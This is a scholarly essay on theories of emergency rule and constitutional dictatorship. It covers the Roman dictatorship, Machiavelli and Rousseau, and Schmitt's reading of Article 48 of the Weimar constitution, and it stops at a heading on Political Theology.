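# Theories of the State of Exception and Constitutional Dictatorship

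## What emergency rule is and what a theory of it must explain

Emergency rule is government using powers that officials do not normally hold, such as the power to detain people without charge, make law by decree or put soldiers on the streets. It is common. About nine in ten constitutions provide for it, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. During the COVID-19 pandemic, at least 125 national governments declared one on health grounds alone.

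Theorists find emergency rule troubling because a constitution limits who may do what, and by which steps, before anyone knows what the next crisis will be. Suppose a country's law forbids the government to move people out of their homes until parliament has debated the order for a month. One evening, engineers report that the dam above a town will fail before morning. The rule is sensible, since governments have often driven people off their land for bad reasons, but obeying it now would prevent the government from evacuating the town in time.

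John Locke gave the classic account of the difficulty in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). A legislature is not always sitting, is usually too large and slow for urgent business, and cannot foresee every accident. Some laws also do harm if officials apply them rigidly. Locke's example is a law that would forbid pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire spreading from next door. He concluded that the executive must have some room to act without the law, and occasionally against it, and he called this power prerogative. Jean-Jacques Rousseau started from a similar point in *The Dictatorship*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). Since nobody can foresee everything, he thought it a mistake to make institutions so strong that nobody can suspend them.

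The argument proves less than it seems to, because slowness and lack of foresight are separate problems. The dam is a problem of slowness, and a competent drafter could have solved it years ago with an exception for floods. Drafters often write such exceptions. In *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, Horváth (2025) counted sixty-six separate sets of emergency rules across forty constitutions. Thirty of the constitutions provide for war, twenty-five for internal crises and eighteen for disasters. Most of what drafters cannot foresee is the date and the particulars. But some dangers are ones nobody listed, and some familiar dangers turn out to need a power nobody granted. Much of the theory of emergency rule is an argument about how many such cases there are and what to do about them.

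### The terms

A state of emergency exists when someone with legal authority declares it and the declaration gives officials powers they do not normally have. A state of exception is a condition in which the normal legal order, or part of it, is suspended. The two can coincide, but the second term is much more contested because theorists disagree about whether such a condition lies inside the law. The term "state of exception" belongs to the German constitutional tradition. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* (Scheppele 2008) discusses that tradition alongside the French state of siege and the martial law of English-speaking countries.

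Under a state of siege, the government gives the army wide powers on terms the legislature has set in advance. Martial law in its older sense also meant military rule over civilians, but without terms set by statute. The phrase had once applied only to soldiers. The *Radical Philosophy* article *Whatever happened to martial law?* recounts that by the nineteenth century, writers such as the historian Henry Hallam used it to mean that the army kept public order and civil jurisdiction was suspended during a rebellion. Townshend observes in *Martial Law* that Britain, unlike many continental states, had no clear concept of a state of siege, and attributes this to the absence of foreign invasion and the weakness of revolutionary movements at home.

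Bjørnskov and Voigt, following the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, point out that in a state of siege the legislature is the main check on emergency powers and can act while the state of siege is in force. Under martial law, that role falls to the ordinary courts, which step in only after martial law ends.

The name of an emergency regime is a poor guide to its scope or legal basis. In Romania a "state of siege" covers every threat to sovereignty, independence and territory, and a separate "state of war" ranks above it. Translators sometimes render Moldova's "state of siege" as "martial law". Portugal distinguishes its state of siege from its state of emergency by how grave the danger is, whatever its source. France's *état d'urgence*, probably the best-known emergency regime in Europe, does not appear in the French constitution; Horváth notes that an act of parliament created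 it.

Dictatorship, in the classical sense, means a temporary office or commission with extraordinary power to deal with a named crisis. It comes from republican Rome and has little to do with the lasting autocracies the word now brings to mind. Rousseau distinguished it from a milder remedy, in which one or two members of the government take charge and the laws keep their full authority. A dictator, in his account, silences the laws and "can do anything, except make laws".

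That restriction rests on a view of sovereignty, the final authority in a state. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau defined sovereignty as the exercise of the general will, meaning the will of the people directed at their common good. On this view, a dictator may interrupt the sovereign's lawmaking for a while but cannot take it over. In the 1920s, the German jurist Carl Schmitt linked sovereignty to emergency rule by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, a definition many later writers have disputed.

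### Five working parts

Because the names are misleading, it is safer to compare emergency arrangements by how they work. The same five questions apply to each, even if its rules don't address all of them.

- Declaration: who decides that there is an emergency, and by what test?
- Appointment: who then holds the power?
- Scope: what may that person or body do?
- Ending: when does the power lapse, and who can stop it sooner or prolong it?
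- Later judgement: who decides afterwards whether the holder acted rightly, and with what consequences?

Bjørnskov and Voigt use a similar six-item list that separates the conditions for an emergency from the power to declare one.

The obvious failure in declaring an emergency is a false alarm that nobody can challenge. Canada's War Measures Act, which parliament passed in response to the First World War, made this possible. *Emergency Powers and the Emergencies Act* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2020) explains that the cabinet could proclaim that war existed or that it apprehended one, and the proclamation was itself proof of the fact, so a court had nothing left to examine. The opposite failure gets less attention. If too many people must agree, a real emergency may go undeclared while they argue. Constitutions have moved in both directions. Between 1950 and 2017, the share of those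 with emergency provisions that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 to 81 per cent, though some heads of state act only on the advice of ministers. The share that required another body's approval also rose, from 44 to 56 per cent.

Appointment matters because people who gain power by declaring an emergency have a reason to declare one. In most countries today, nobody is appointed, and the government that declares the emergency also exercises the powers. The Romans separated the two roles by having one of the consuls, the republic's chief magistrates, name a dictator. Giving power to an outsider is also risky, because the outsider then commands an army and may prefer to keep the power.

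A drafter can make the scope of emergency powers too broad or too narrow. The War Measures Act allowed the Canadian cabinet to make any orders it saw fit for security, defence, peace, order and welfare, and it is hard to think of an order that this would exclude. Rousseau's example of too narrow a grant is Cicero, the consul who put down Catiline's conspiracy in 63 BC. The senate had declined to name a dictator, and Cicero could act effectively only by exceeding a consul's powers. The form of the grant also matters. Twenty-five of the forty constitutions in Horváth's survey have special rules on restricting rights in an emergency. Eight of these list the rights that the government may restrict, which protects all the others, while ten list the rights that it may not restrict, which leaves the rest open to restriction. Two more combine the methods, and the remaining five give a general authorisation.

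Rousseau wanted a dictatorship's term to be very short and impossible to extend, because he thought a state in crisis is soon either lost or saved, and that the office is then idle or tyrannical. The familiar failure is an emergency that never ends, but a deadline can also come too early. Schwab (2026) describes a governor of Kentucky who declares a disaster after a run of storms and has thirty days to deal with it, unless the legislature convenes and votes for more. The legislature is part-time, and if its members cannot or will not return, the state's recovery effort stalls, along with federal help. Rousseau's premise that a crisis ends quickly fits an invasion or a conspiracy fairly well, but it is a rather bad fit for rebuilding several counties.

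Later judgement can fail because no judge exists. Locke argued that if a ruler who holds prerogative also controls when the legislature meets, there is "no judge on earth" between the two, and the people can only appeal to heaven, by which he meant resistance. Some constitutions deliberately prevent judgement by exempting state servants from liability for what they do under martial law. Where courts have jurisdiction, the timing of their rulings matters. The United States Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that the army could not try a civilian while the ordinary courts were open, but the Civil War had ended the year before. In *Korematsu* (1944), during the Second World War, the same court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Severe judgement can also delay action, because an official who expects prison for evacuating the town below the dam may wait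 until morning.

The parts depend on one another. A strict time limit does little if the same person can declare a new emergency the next day, and a wide grant of power is less alarming if it lapses in a week. Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index of how much power constitutions give the executive in emergencies, from 0 (the tightest limits) to 1 (no effective limits). They simply added up its components because there was no accepted theory of how to weigh one limit against another. Democracies and autocracies had the same average score, 0.31. Bjørnskov and Voigt don't choose among the possible explanations, but one is that autocrats ignore the written limits and face no political consequences. A theory of emergency rule therefore has to explain both what the rules should be and why anyone would obey them.

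### Constitution or ordinary statute

That index is also limited because it covers only the text of constitutions, and much emergency power comes from elsewhere. In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino distinguish two models of emergency power. In what they call the neo-Roman model, the constitution itself contains a special regime for emergencies that, once activated, displaces part of the normal order. In the legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary statute that delegates special powers to the executive. The legislature is then supposed to monitor how the executive uses these powers, investigate abuses, and extend or withdraw the powers as needed.

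The War Measures Act and the Kentucky rule belong to the legislative model. France has both constitutional and statutory provisions for emergencies, since Article 16 of its constitution gives the president exceptional powers and the *état d'urgence* is based on statute.

Neither emergency statutes nor constitutional emergency regimes are plainly safer. A statute leaves the constitution in force, so courts can in principle review both the statute and what officials do under it, and a later parliament can repeal it. But a frightened majority can pass one in a few days, and unless it contains an expiry date, it remains law after the fear has passed. A constitutional regime is harder to create and easier to notice, but it writes the suspension of normal limits into the document meant to impose them.

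### Inside the law, against it or outside it

Suppose an official gives the order and evacuates the town below the dam that night. Theorists give three accounts of what the official has legally done.

On the first view, the official used a legal power, or should have had one to use. The law can provide for emergencies, and a court can ask afterwards whether the danger was real and whether the response stayed within bounds. Scheppele calls people who hold this view legalists. The difficulty is that a power wide enough to cover every unforeseen danger may not restrain anyone. Everything the Canadian cabinet did under the War Measures Act could be lawful, so a citizen could learn very little from knowing that an action was lawful.

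The second answer is that the official broke the law and may have been right to do so. The rule about a month's debate does not change, and the official has to ask the public or a court for forgiveness. This keeps the exceptional act from becoming a precedent, but it relies on a public willing to refuse forgiveness, possibly to a popular government that has just claimed to save its life. Poole (2008) examines both this position and the legalist one, taking David Dyzenhaus as the leading legalist and Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet as the advocates of acting outside the law.

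Others hold that in a true exception the normal rules no longer apply, so the order is neither legal nor illegal, only a decision that somebody made. Scheppele's division into legalists and extralegalists puts this view in the same camp as the previous one, but only the previous view allows a trial afterwards, since a person who acted where no rule applied did not break one. The amount of law that real emergencies produce is some evidence against the idea of a gap in the law. Governments in a crisis issue hundreds of decrees and regulations to tell their own officials what to do.

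Locke does not fit neatly into any of the three. Prerogative may go against the letter of the law, but Locke derived it from a law of nature that the preservation of society comes first. An official who uses it can therefore break the written law while obeying natural law.

Theorists disagree mainly about whether a rule can cover unforeseen cases and still limit the person who invokes it. Legalists think it can, at least if the rule governs procedure and leaves the substance open. Their opponents think such a rule either fails in the crisis or damages ordinary law by stretching it.

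### The theorists and their crises

Each of the main theorists wrote with a particular emergency in mind, and it influenced what they feared. Schmitt (1888–1985) wrote *Dictatorship* (1921) and *Political Theology* (1922) in the early years of the Weimar Republic, when the German president was using emergency decrees against armed uprisings. Rossiter (1917–1970) looked back in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) on how four democracies had governed through two world wars and the Depression.

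Nearly everyone else in the modern debate was responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gross, a legal scholar, argued for openly breaking the law in 2003, as the United States and its allies were widening their powers against terrorism. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, published "The Emergency Constitution" in 2004 because he worried that each new attack would bring more repressive laws. Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher in Toronto, answered the sceptics about legality in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), with the detention of terrorism suspects as a central case. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben wrote *State of Exception* (2003) with the same detentions in mind, and above all the American military order of November 2001. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, defended the government's response to terrorism in *Terror in the Balance* (2007)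 and added the financial crisis of 2008 to their evidence in *The Executive Unbound* (2010).

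## The Roman dictatorship: separating those who appoint from the one who rules

Several of these theorists look back to the dictatorship of the Roman republic, which Rossiter considered the most successful emergency office on record. Its main safeguard was that the consul who named a dictator had to choose someone else and then take orders from him.

Rome had no written constitution, and its public law was largely custom. Historians infer the rules of the dictatorship from what some eighty-five dictators did, relying heavily on Livy, who wrote about two centuries after the last of them. When a historian writes that a dictator could not do something, the evidence is often only that no dictator did it, or that one tried and failed.

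The dictatorship made up for a weakness in Rome's ordinary government, which made it hard for anyone to become king but also hard for anyone to take charge. The two consuls served for a year and each could veto the other, while the lesser magistrates ran their own departments with little supervision. Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, compares this to an American cabinet whose members are elected separately and do not report to one another.

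### From the senate's advice to resignation

A dictatorship usually began when the senate advised the consuls to name a dictator. The advice did not bind them, but they almost always took it. In 431 BC they refused, and gave way only under pressure from the tribunes, the officials who protected the common people. Even then the consuls could not agree on a name, so they drew lots for the right to choose.

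The consul made the nomination alone and at night. No law set any qualifications, and he could name anyone except himself, so a consul who wanted the job had to persuade his colleague to name him. Publius Claudius Pulcher, consul in 249 BC, had bungled a campaign and was furious when the senate told him to name a dictator, so he named his freedman, Claudius Glicia. Public outrage forced Glicia to resign, but his name stayed on the official list because the appointment was valid. One of the popular assemblies may also have had to confirm a new dictator's command, though Devereaux knows of no case in which it refused.

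Each dictator had a named task, or *causa*. The most common formula, "for the business to be done", in practice meant a war. Other dictators held elections while both consuls were away, put down unrest, or performed a ritual such as driving a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple to ward off plague. In 216 BC one took office just to enrol new senators, because so many had died fighting Hannibal at Cannae. A dictator also chose a deputy, the master of the horse, whom he could not dismiss and whose office ended with his own.

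A dictator resigned when he had finished his task, and on the usual account after six months at the latest. Cincinnatus resigned after fifteen days in 458 BC, and he or a relative held the office again in 439 and gave it up after twenty-one days. Resigning was normal, but doing so this quickly was unusual. Devereaux points out that because the term was so short, a dictator had little to gain by serving all of it, whereas one who solved the crisis and left early earned a reputation for public spirit.

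The consuls had a reason not to exaggerate a danger, since naming a dictator put them under another man's orders. Machiavelli, in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* (1531), noticed this humiliation and thought the Romans had handled it wisely, writing that wounds people choose to give themselves hurt less than wounds from others. But proud consuls might also wait too long, as they nearly did in 431 BC. The rule also could not prevent appointments on a false pretext. In 352 BC Gaius Julius Iullus became dictator, supposedly to fight a war but really to get two patricians, members of the old aristocracy, elected as consuls in breach of a recent law.

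### What a dictator could not do

A dictator had almost complete power within his task and much less outside it. Manius Valerius became dictator in 494 BC to fight a war while the plebeians were in revolt at home. He won the war and urged the senate to compromise with the plebeians. When it refused, he said that he could not settle the quarrel as dictator, and resigned. In 363, a consul appointed Lucius Manlius dictator to drive a nail in a religious ritual, but Manlius began raising troops for a war of his own. He had to resign before he could march, and faced prosecution the following year.

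The other magistrates stayed in office under the dictator's authority. He needed the senate's permission to draw money from the treasury. He could not make a statute by himself, but he could propose one to an assembly. Quintus Hortensius, named dictator in 287 BC to end a plebeian walkout, used this power to pass a law that made the resolutions of the plebeian assembly binding on every citizen. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, cited in van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship*, lists seven dictators who significantly changed the structure of government by legislation. Rousseau's rule that a dictator can do anything except make laws is therefore true of Rome only in the narrow sense that a dictator could not make them alone.

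The six-month limit is doubtful too. Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century historian who did most to systematise Roman public law, called it absolute. But according to the legal historian Marc de Wilde, on whom van den Berge relies, six of the ninety-four recorded dictators stayed well past it. No surviving source reports a dispute about any of the six, which is stronger evidence against an absolute limit than the six cases alone. In *Dictator*, Wilson (2021) suggests that the limit may have applied to the earliest dictators, who set a stricter example by leaving as soon as they had finished, and that it then fell out of use as a result. Among sixty-six cases, he found one dictator who tried to stay beyond his mandate.

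Historians also disagree about whether a citizen could appeal to the people against a dictator's sentence. Van den Berge thinks not, but some ancient accounts describe such appeals. The political theorist Andreas Kalyvas says in *Dictatorship* that the tribunes' veto could lapse along with the right of appeal. But Devereaux says the tribunes were outside the dictator's power, and in some stories tribunes threaten to veto elections that a dictator is holding.

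Most authorities think that nobody could prosecute a dictator, even after he left office, for what he had done in it. The prosecution of Manlius suggests otherwise, as does the surviving text of a Roman law against extortion by officials. Custom may have changed over three centuries, or a dictator who had just won a war may have got away with things that a less popular one could not.

### How often the Romans used it

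Between 501 and 202 BC about seventy men served roughly eighty-five dictatorships, or one every three or four years, though totals vary slightly and van den Berge counts eighty-eight. These can't be divided exactly between war, elections and ritual, because ancient writers recorded the formula only some of the time and a dictator could have two tasks at once. The shift from war to elections is clearer. Until the first war with Carthage began in 264 BC, most dictators led armies, and seventeen dictatorships fall within the Second Samnite War (327–304) alone. About a dozen dictators served during the war against Hannibal (218–201), and eight of them held elections. Ritual dictators seem to have been rare throughout.

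Many dictators were therefore more like spare magistrates than saviours of the state. Wilson dates the practice of appointing a dictator for a single limited task to 363 BC, and sees later military dictators as extra commanders for times when the consuls were busy. Even in war, dictators seldom had the best commands. They won only five of the roughly seventy-five triumphs (victory parades for generals) that Rome held between 363 and 264 BC.

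Devereaux emphasises that none of the roughly eighty-five dictatorships ended in a seizure of the state. But a dictator appointed to supervise a vote had no army, and so had little chance of seizing power. The smaller group who commanded troops is a better test, and they gave up power too.

### Fabius Maximus in 217 BC

In the summer of 217 BC Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene and killed one of the consuls. The other consul was in the north, with Hannibal's forces between him and Rome, so nobody with the right to name a dictator was within reach. The Romans instead chose Quintus Fabius Maximus as dictator by popular vote. The voters also chose his master of the horse, Marcus Minucius, although the dictator normally made that choice.

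Fabius refused to fight a pitched battle. He followed Hannibal at a distance, had the countryside stripped of supplies and waited. This strategy was sensible but very unpopular. Minucius wanted to fight, and after he won a minor engagement the people voted him powers equal to those of Fabius. The two men divided the army. Hannibal then trapped Minucius near Geronium, and Fabius had to rescue him. Fabius gave up his command when his six-month term ended, with Hannibal still in Italy. In 216 the new consuls fought Hannibal at Cannae and suffered one of the worst defeats in Roman history.

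Fabius took only the power that others gave him. The voters broke with custom each time, at first because no consul was available to appoint a dictator and later because they disliked his strategy. Their control over the dictator interfered with his command, whereas theorists of emergency rule usually worry about a ruler who escapes control. The vote for Minucius ended the single command that a dictator was meant to provide. The rule on appointment also made no provision for a crisis in which neither consul could act.

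The time limit was also a problem in a long war. It suited a raid by a neighbouring city, but Hannibal stayed in Italy until 203. Devereaux, like later Romans, blames Cannae on the abandonment of Fabius's strategy. That may be right, but even a dictator with undivided authority would have left office before the battle, and the consuls who followed him were free to fight.

### Why the office lapsed, and what replaced it

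After 202 BC the Romans named no dictator for 120 years. Their wars in Greece, Spain, Africa and Asia usually lasted several years, so a six-month commander was of little use. They sent proconsuls instead, men with a consul's powers whose commands the senate could extend. Rome could have several at once, and with proconsuls abroad, a consul was usually free to hold elections at home. Wilson adds that the senate had grown in confidence, and that the nobles preferred to act collectively rather than entrust a crisis to one of their number.

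A proconsul had no colleague to veto him, and van den Berge compares his position in his province to a dictator's. Power like a dictator's had therefore moved overseas, where it lasted longer and nobody expected the holder to resign within weeks.

Rome had never depended on dictators alone. *Crisis Management during the Roman Republic* (Golden, 2013) describes two other measures. A declaration of *tumultus* recognised a danger close to the city and allowed magistrates to ignore exemptions from military service. A *iustitium*, which Agamben later made central to his theory, halted public and commercial business. When Hannibal marched on Rome in 211, the Romans appointed no dictator and, as far as the sources show, declared no *tumultus*. They gave military command to every former dictator, consul and censor and kept the senate in continuous session. Golden's 2008 dissertation, *Emergency measures*,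 concluded that Roman responses to crises were often improvised.

The new danger in the late second century BC was violence between Roman politicians. When the senate wanted to act against the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC, the consul refused, which also ruled out naming a dictator. About a decade later, the senate acted against his brother Gaius by passing what historians call its final decree, in which it instructed the consul to see that the republic came to no harm. Golden examines ten uses of the decree, the last against Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, in 43 BC.

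The decree had few of the dictatorship's safeguards. The senate declared the emergency, but the sitting consul dealt with it, even if he was a party to the quarrel. The decree set no task beyond keeping the state safe, had no deadline of its own, and did not specify what the consul was allowed to do. On Golden's reading, it gave him no new powers or immunity and only publicly declared an emergency. Lucius Opimius, the consul who acted against Gaius Gracchus, later had to answer for his actions, as did Cicero for putting Catiline's supporters to death.

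Rousseau thought the Romans were wrong to exchange the dictatorship for the decree. He argued in *The Dictatorship* that a dictator could have dealt with Catiline lawfully, and so could not have been accused as Cicero was. He thought Cicero was justly honoured for saving Rome and justly punished for breaking its laws, and he described Cicero's recall from exile as a pardon. Cicero's case at least shows that later judgement was possible under the decree, although it came years after the killings, too late to protect the people killed.

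### Sulla and Caesar

Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title in 82 BC after winning a civil war. One consul was dead and the other had fled. Custom called for an *interrex*, a caretaker who served for five days only to hold elections. Sulla had the senate choose one, then made him propose a law appointing Sulla dictator. The assembly passed it while Sulla's soldiers were killing his opponents.

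The law removed the separation between the man who wanted the office and the people who gave it. It also set a task no earlier dictator had been given, to write laws and reconstitute the state. A dictator with that task decides for himself when he has finished. The law gave Sulla immunity for everything he had done and would do, so no one could judge him later either. Wilson notes that Sulla ordered his purges while still a proconsul, and used the dictatorship mainly to reform institutions. He had resigned by the beginning of 79 BC.

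Caesar first held the office in 49 BC, for eleven days, to run elections. This was close to the office's traditional use, except that he was a candidate and won. He became dictator again in 48, received a ten-year term in 46, and early in 44 became dictator *perpetuo*. Wilson takes *perpetuo* to mean "without interruption", which would have let Caesar resign whenever he liked. Senators killed him within two months. Mark Antony then had the office abolished and made it a crime to propose a dictator.

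### Machiavelli's defence and Rousseau's

Machiavelli was answering an unnamed writer who blamed the dictatorship for the tyranny that followed. He replied that "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". Caesar had an army he had commanded for years, and if the title had not existed he would have found another. Later history supports Machiavelli. In 22 BC a delegation begged Augustus to become dictator, but he declined and ruled Rome for the rest of his life without the title.

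Machiavelli also made a positive argument, which began, like Locke's later one, from the slowness of ordinary government. He concluded that a republic without a lawful remedy must either keep its rules and perish or break them to survive. Breaking them may do good at the time, but it sets an example that people will later use for bad ends. He therefore wanted the law to provide a remedy for every unforeseen event, and pointed to Venice, where a small council could decide urgent matters without consulting anyone.

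Machiavelli thought the Roman version safe because the term was short, the authority was limited and the people were not corrupt. His claim that no dictator ever harmed the republic is weaker than it sounds because it covers only dictators appointed in the regular way, which excludes Sulla and Caesar. He also believed that a dictator could not undo the city's old institutions and create new ones, but Hortensius came very close to doing so with his law.

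Rousseau worried less that the dictatorship would be abused than that it would be overused. Early Rome had named dictators for elections and ceremonies, and he feared that people would come to see the title as empty. He thought late Rome made the opposite mistake, avoiding the office out of groundless fear. A magistrate inside a weakly defended capital could not enslave Rome, he argued, and the real threat came from its armies elsewhere. Machiavelli also saw the danger there. But a dictator in the city who was too weak to threaten the republic might also have been too weak to defend it against Sulla, which raises a difficulty for Rousseau's remedy of using the office more readily.

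Kalyvas finds that Rousseau never explained who would declare the emergency and appoint the dictator in his ideal republic, which has neither a senate nor consuls. The sovereign people cannot make the appointment, because in Rousseau's theory they may decide only general matters, and choosing one man for one crisis is a particular act. Rousseau thus borrowed the Roman dictatorship without the appointment procedure that had made it tolerable.

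### The case against the office

In *The Tyranny of Dictatorship* (2007), Kalyvas shows that two Greek historians of Rome, Dionysius of Halicarnassus and Appian, found the dictator and the tyrant almost identical. They described the dictatorship as "temporary tyranny by consent" and the tyrant as a permanent dictator. On this view, the time limit and the consent change how long people endure absolute power, but not the power itself.

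In a later essay, Kalyvas adds an argument about class. Dionysius presented the dictatorship as a device the patricians used to control the poor, who were rebelling over debt and land. In his account, a speaker in the senate promises that a dictator will cut off the diseased part of the city. Centuries later, Montesquieu also concluded that the patricians used the dictatorship to control the poor.

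Dionysius and Appian both wrote after Sulla and Caesar, and probably projected recent horrors onto the early dictatorship. The traditional stories also fit the class argument poorly. Valerius pressed the senate to compromise in 494, and Hortensius gave the plebeian assembly its greatest victory. In 368 Marcus Furius Camillus tried to force the plebeians to submit, but the dictator who followed him had to make major concessions. Wilson sees the domestic dictators as arbitrators who punished ringleaders and spared their followers, but his evidence is no more secure than Kalyvas's. Livy wanted to give his readers examples of good and bad character, and some historians doubt that the earliest dictators named to deal with unrest existed.

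One part of Kalyvas's criticism holds despite these doubts. The senate usually called for a dictator, and a consul named one, normally a former consul. Those who appointed the dictator came from the same small governing class as he did, so separating the two roles protected senators from one another much better than it protected debtors from the senate.

### Why dictators gave up power

Devereaux argues that dictators stepped down because they lacked the means to keep power. The other magistrates were still in office and had no reason to obey a man who overstayed. His soldiers were citizens who would soon go back to their farms, and to keep power he would have had to persuade them to abolish their own voting assemblies. A few months was also too short to win their personal loyalty. Rivalry among the nobles helped, since every ambitious man expected his own turn at high office and would have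 lost it under a permanent ruler.

Van den Berge thinks custom restrained dictators more than any formal rule did, particularly *fides*, the good faith that Romans expected of anyone who held a public trust. Fides was also a goddess, with a temple near Jupiter's, so a magistrate who betrayed his trust broke a religious duty as well as a legal and a moral one.

The two accounts are compatible, but the end of the republic suggests that custom depended more on the material conditions than the reverse. Van den Berge's best statement of the ideal comes from Cicero's *On Duties*, written in 44 BC, a few months after the death of Caesar, who had ignored that ideal as dictator. Romans could still describe the duty well, but by then generals held commands for years and soldiers relied on them for land and pay. Sulla is the best evidence for the strength of custom. He had a loyal army and no deadline,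 but he still resigned, apparently in imitation of the early dictators. Thirty-five years later, Caesar had the same advantages and kept the office.

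## Schmitt on dictatorship and the decision on the exception

Cincinnatus and Sulla were both dictators, but Cincinnatus had to win a war so that Rome could return to its ordinary government, whereas Sulla had to reconstitute the state. Schmitt thought the writers of his own day no longer recognised this difference. In the preliminary remarks to his *Dictatorship* (1921), he complained that they used "dictator" for almost anyone who ruled in person through a centralised state, including Bismarck, Disraeli and even Pope Pius IX.

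Schmitt's own definition of dictatorship was narrower. In a 1926 encyclopedia entry, which Endnotes has published in English, he defined it as the use of state power, free of legal limits, to overcome an abnormal situation such as war or civil unrest. This definition presupposes some idea of normal life, which the dictator must either restore or create for the first time. Schmitt's two kinds of dictatorship correspond to those two tasks.

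### Commissarial and sovereign dictatorship

A commissarial dictator is appointed to deal with a crisis by someone with authority under an existing constitution. He may suspend parts of that constitution while the crisis lasts, but he may not replace it. Within his commission, his measures are judged by whether they work. Schmitt found examples in Rome and in the commissioners whom absolute monarchs sent into their provinces. Tracy Strong notes in a foreword to Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) that he also found one in Lincoln's conduct of the American Civil War.

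A sovereign dictator acts without a constitution, because the old one is gone and the new one is not yet in force. He claims to exercise the people's constituent power. Schmitt took this idea from Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a leading theorist of the French Revolution, who separated the nation's unlimited power to make a constitution from the limited powers that officials hold under one. Schmitt thought the most common sovereign dictator in modern democracies is a national assembly that meets after a revolution. His German example was the Weimar National Assembly of 1919, until its constitution took effect. A revolutionary party can also claim the role, governing until it decides that the people can express their will freely.

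| | Commissarial dictatorship | Sovereign dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | An authority under the existing constitution | Whoever holds power once the old constitution has gone |
| Appointment | An office under the existing constitution | The dictator's own claim to act for the people |
| Scope | Any measure the crisis needs, short of a new constitution | Anything, including a new constitution |
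| Ending | When order returns | When the new constitution takes effect |
| Later judgement | The restored authorities | Only bodies the dictator has created |

The theoretical distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship is clear but hard to apply, because much depends on what the dictator will do when the crisis is over, which nobody can observe in advance. A president who closes parliament for three months to put down a revolt looks the same on the first day whether he means to recall it or abolish it. So the dictator's commission protects the constitution only if somebody else can end the commission.

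A different problem with sovereign dictatorship is that there is no formal procedure for finding out what the people want while no constitution is in force, as Lars Vinx points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (revised 2025). Schmitt answered in *The Concept of the Political* (1927) that a people exists politically before it has any constitution, as a group that can tell its friends from its enemies and will fight if it has to. Even if that is true, it gives no way of checking whether a particular dictator speaks for the group. The National Assembly had at least won an election, whereas a party that seizes power and puts off elections until the people are ready has no evidence beyond its own claim that it speaks for them.

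### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

The constitution of 1919 provided for a commissarial dictatorship. Under the second paragraph of Article 48, if public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the measures necessary to restore them, with the army's help if needed. For this purpose he could temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of the post, free expression, assembly, association and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, at once and withdraw the measures if it demanded that he do so. The fifth paragraph left the details to a later statute, which the Reichstag never passed.

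The Weimar president both declared the emergency and held the emergency powers, a combination the Romans had tried to avoid. Only the Reichstag's right to end his measures offset this.

The constitution named seven articles protecting rights that the president could suspend. Most constitutional scholars thought this list was complete and that he had to respect all the other articles. Schmitt told a meeting of his colleagues in Jena in 1924 that the president could override other articles too. Anna-Bettina Kaiser describes the dispute in *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* (Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025).

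One of Schmitt's arguments came from the drafting history. According to George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology*, Schmitt found that different committees had drafted the sentence about necessary measures and the sentence about rights. He concluded that the list restricted only which basic rights the president could suspend, not the president's other measures. Richard Grau, one of his main critics, replied that the sentence about rights was already in the government's draft.

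Schmitt's better argument was about what a constitution is. In the 1928 foreword to *Dictatorship*, he observed that his opponents treated all 181 articles of the Weimar constitution as equally untouchable, from the one that made Germany a republic to the one that gave civil servants the right to see their personnel files. He argued that if every article is an absolute barrier, the dictator cannot do his job of protecting the constitution as a whole. He did accept some limits on the president, who could not use Article 48 to abolish the institutions it depended on, including the Reichstag.

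Government practice fit Schmitt's reading. In the autumn of 1923, under a military state of emergency in Saxony, the commander forbade the state parliament to meet and a government commissioner dismissed the state's ministers. Neither measure can be described as the suspension of one of the seven rights. But the narrow reading might still have been correct and the government's conduct unlawful. Schmitt's reading also let the president decide which clauses belonged to the essence of the constitution and which were minor, like the one on personnel files. Kaiser shows that three years before the lecture, Schmitt had himself warned of the dangers of Article 48 and asked for a restrictive reading.

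Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than a hundred times in the republic's early years, and Kaiser thinks the republic might have collapsed without it. The decisive change came under his successor, Paul von Hindenburg. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected part of the budget of the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, and Hindenburg enacted that part by decree. The Reichstag exercised its right to revoke the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag under a different article and issued a new version of the decree before the election.

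From then on parliament legislated less and less, passing 98 statutes in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932. Over the same three years, emergency decrees rose from 5 to 44 and then to more than 60. Many of them dealt with taxes, salaries and banks, and a list of protected rights did little to limit those. The Reichstag could still have revoked any decree by a simple majority, but the Social Democrats, the largest party until July 1932, mostly chose to tolerate Brüning because they feared what would replace him.

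The narrow reading would not have stopped the worst use of Article 48 either. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber, Hindenburg signed a decree for Hitler's government that suspended exactly the seven rights listed in the article until further notice. The regime never restored them, and neither side's theory of the article's scope offered much guidance on how to end a suspension.

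### The argument of *Political Theology*

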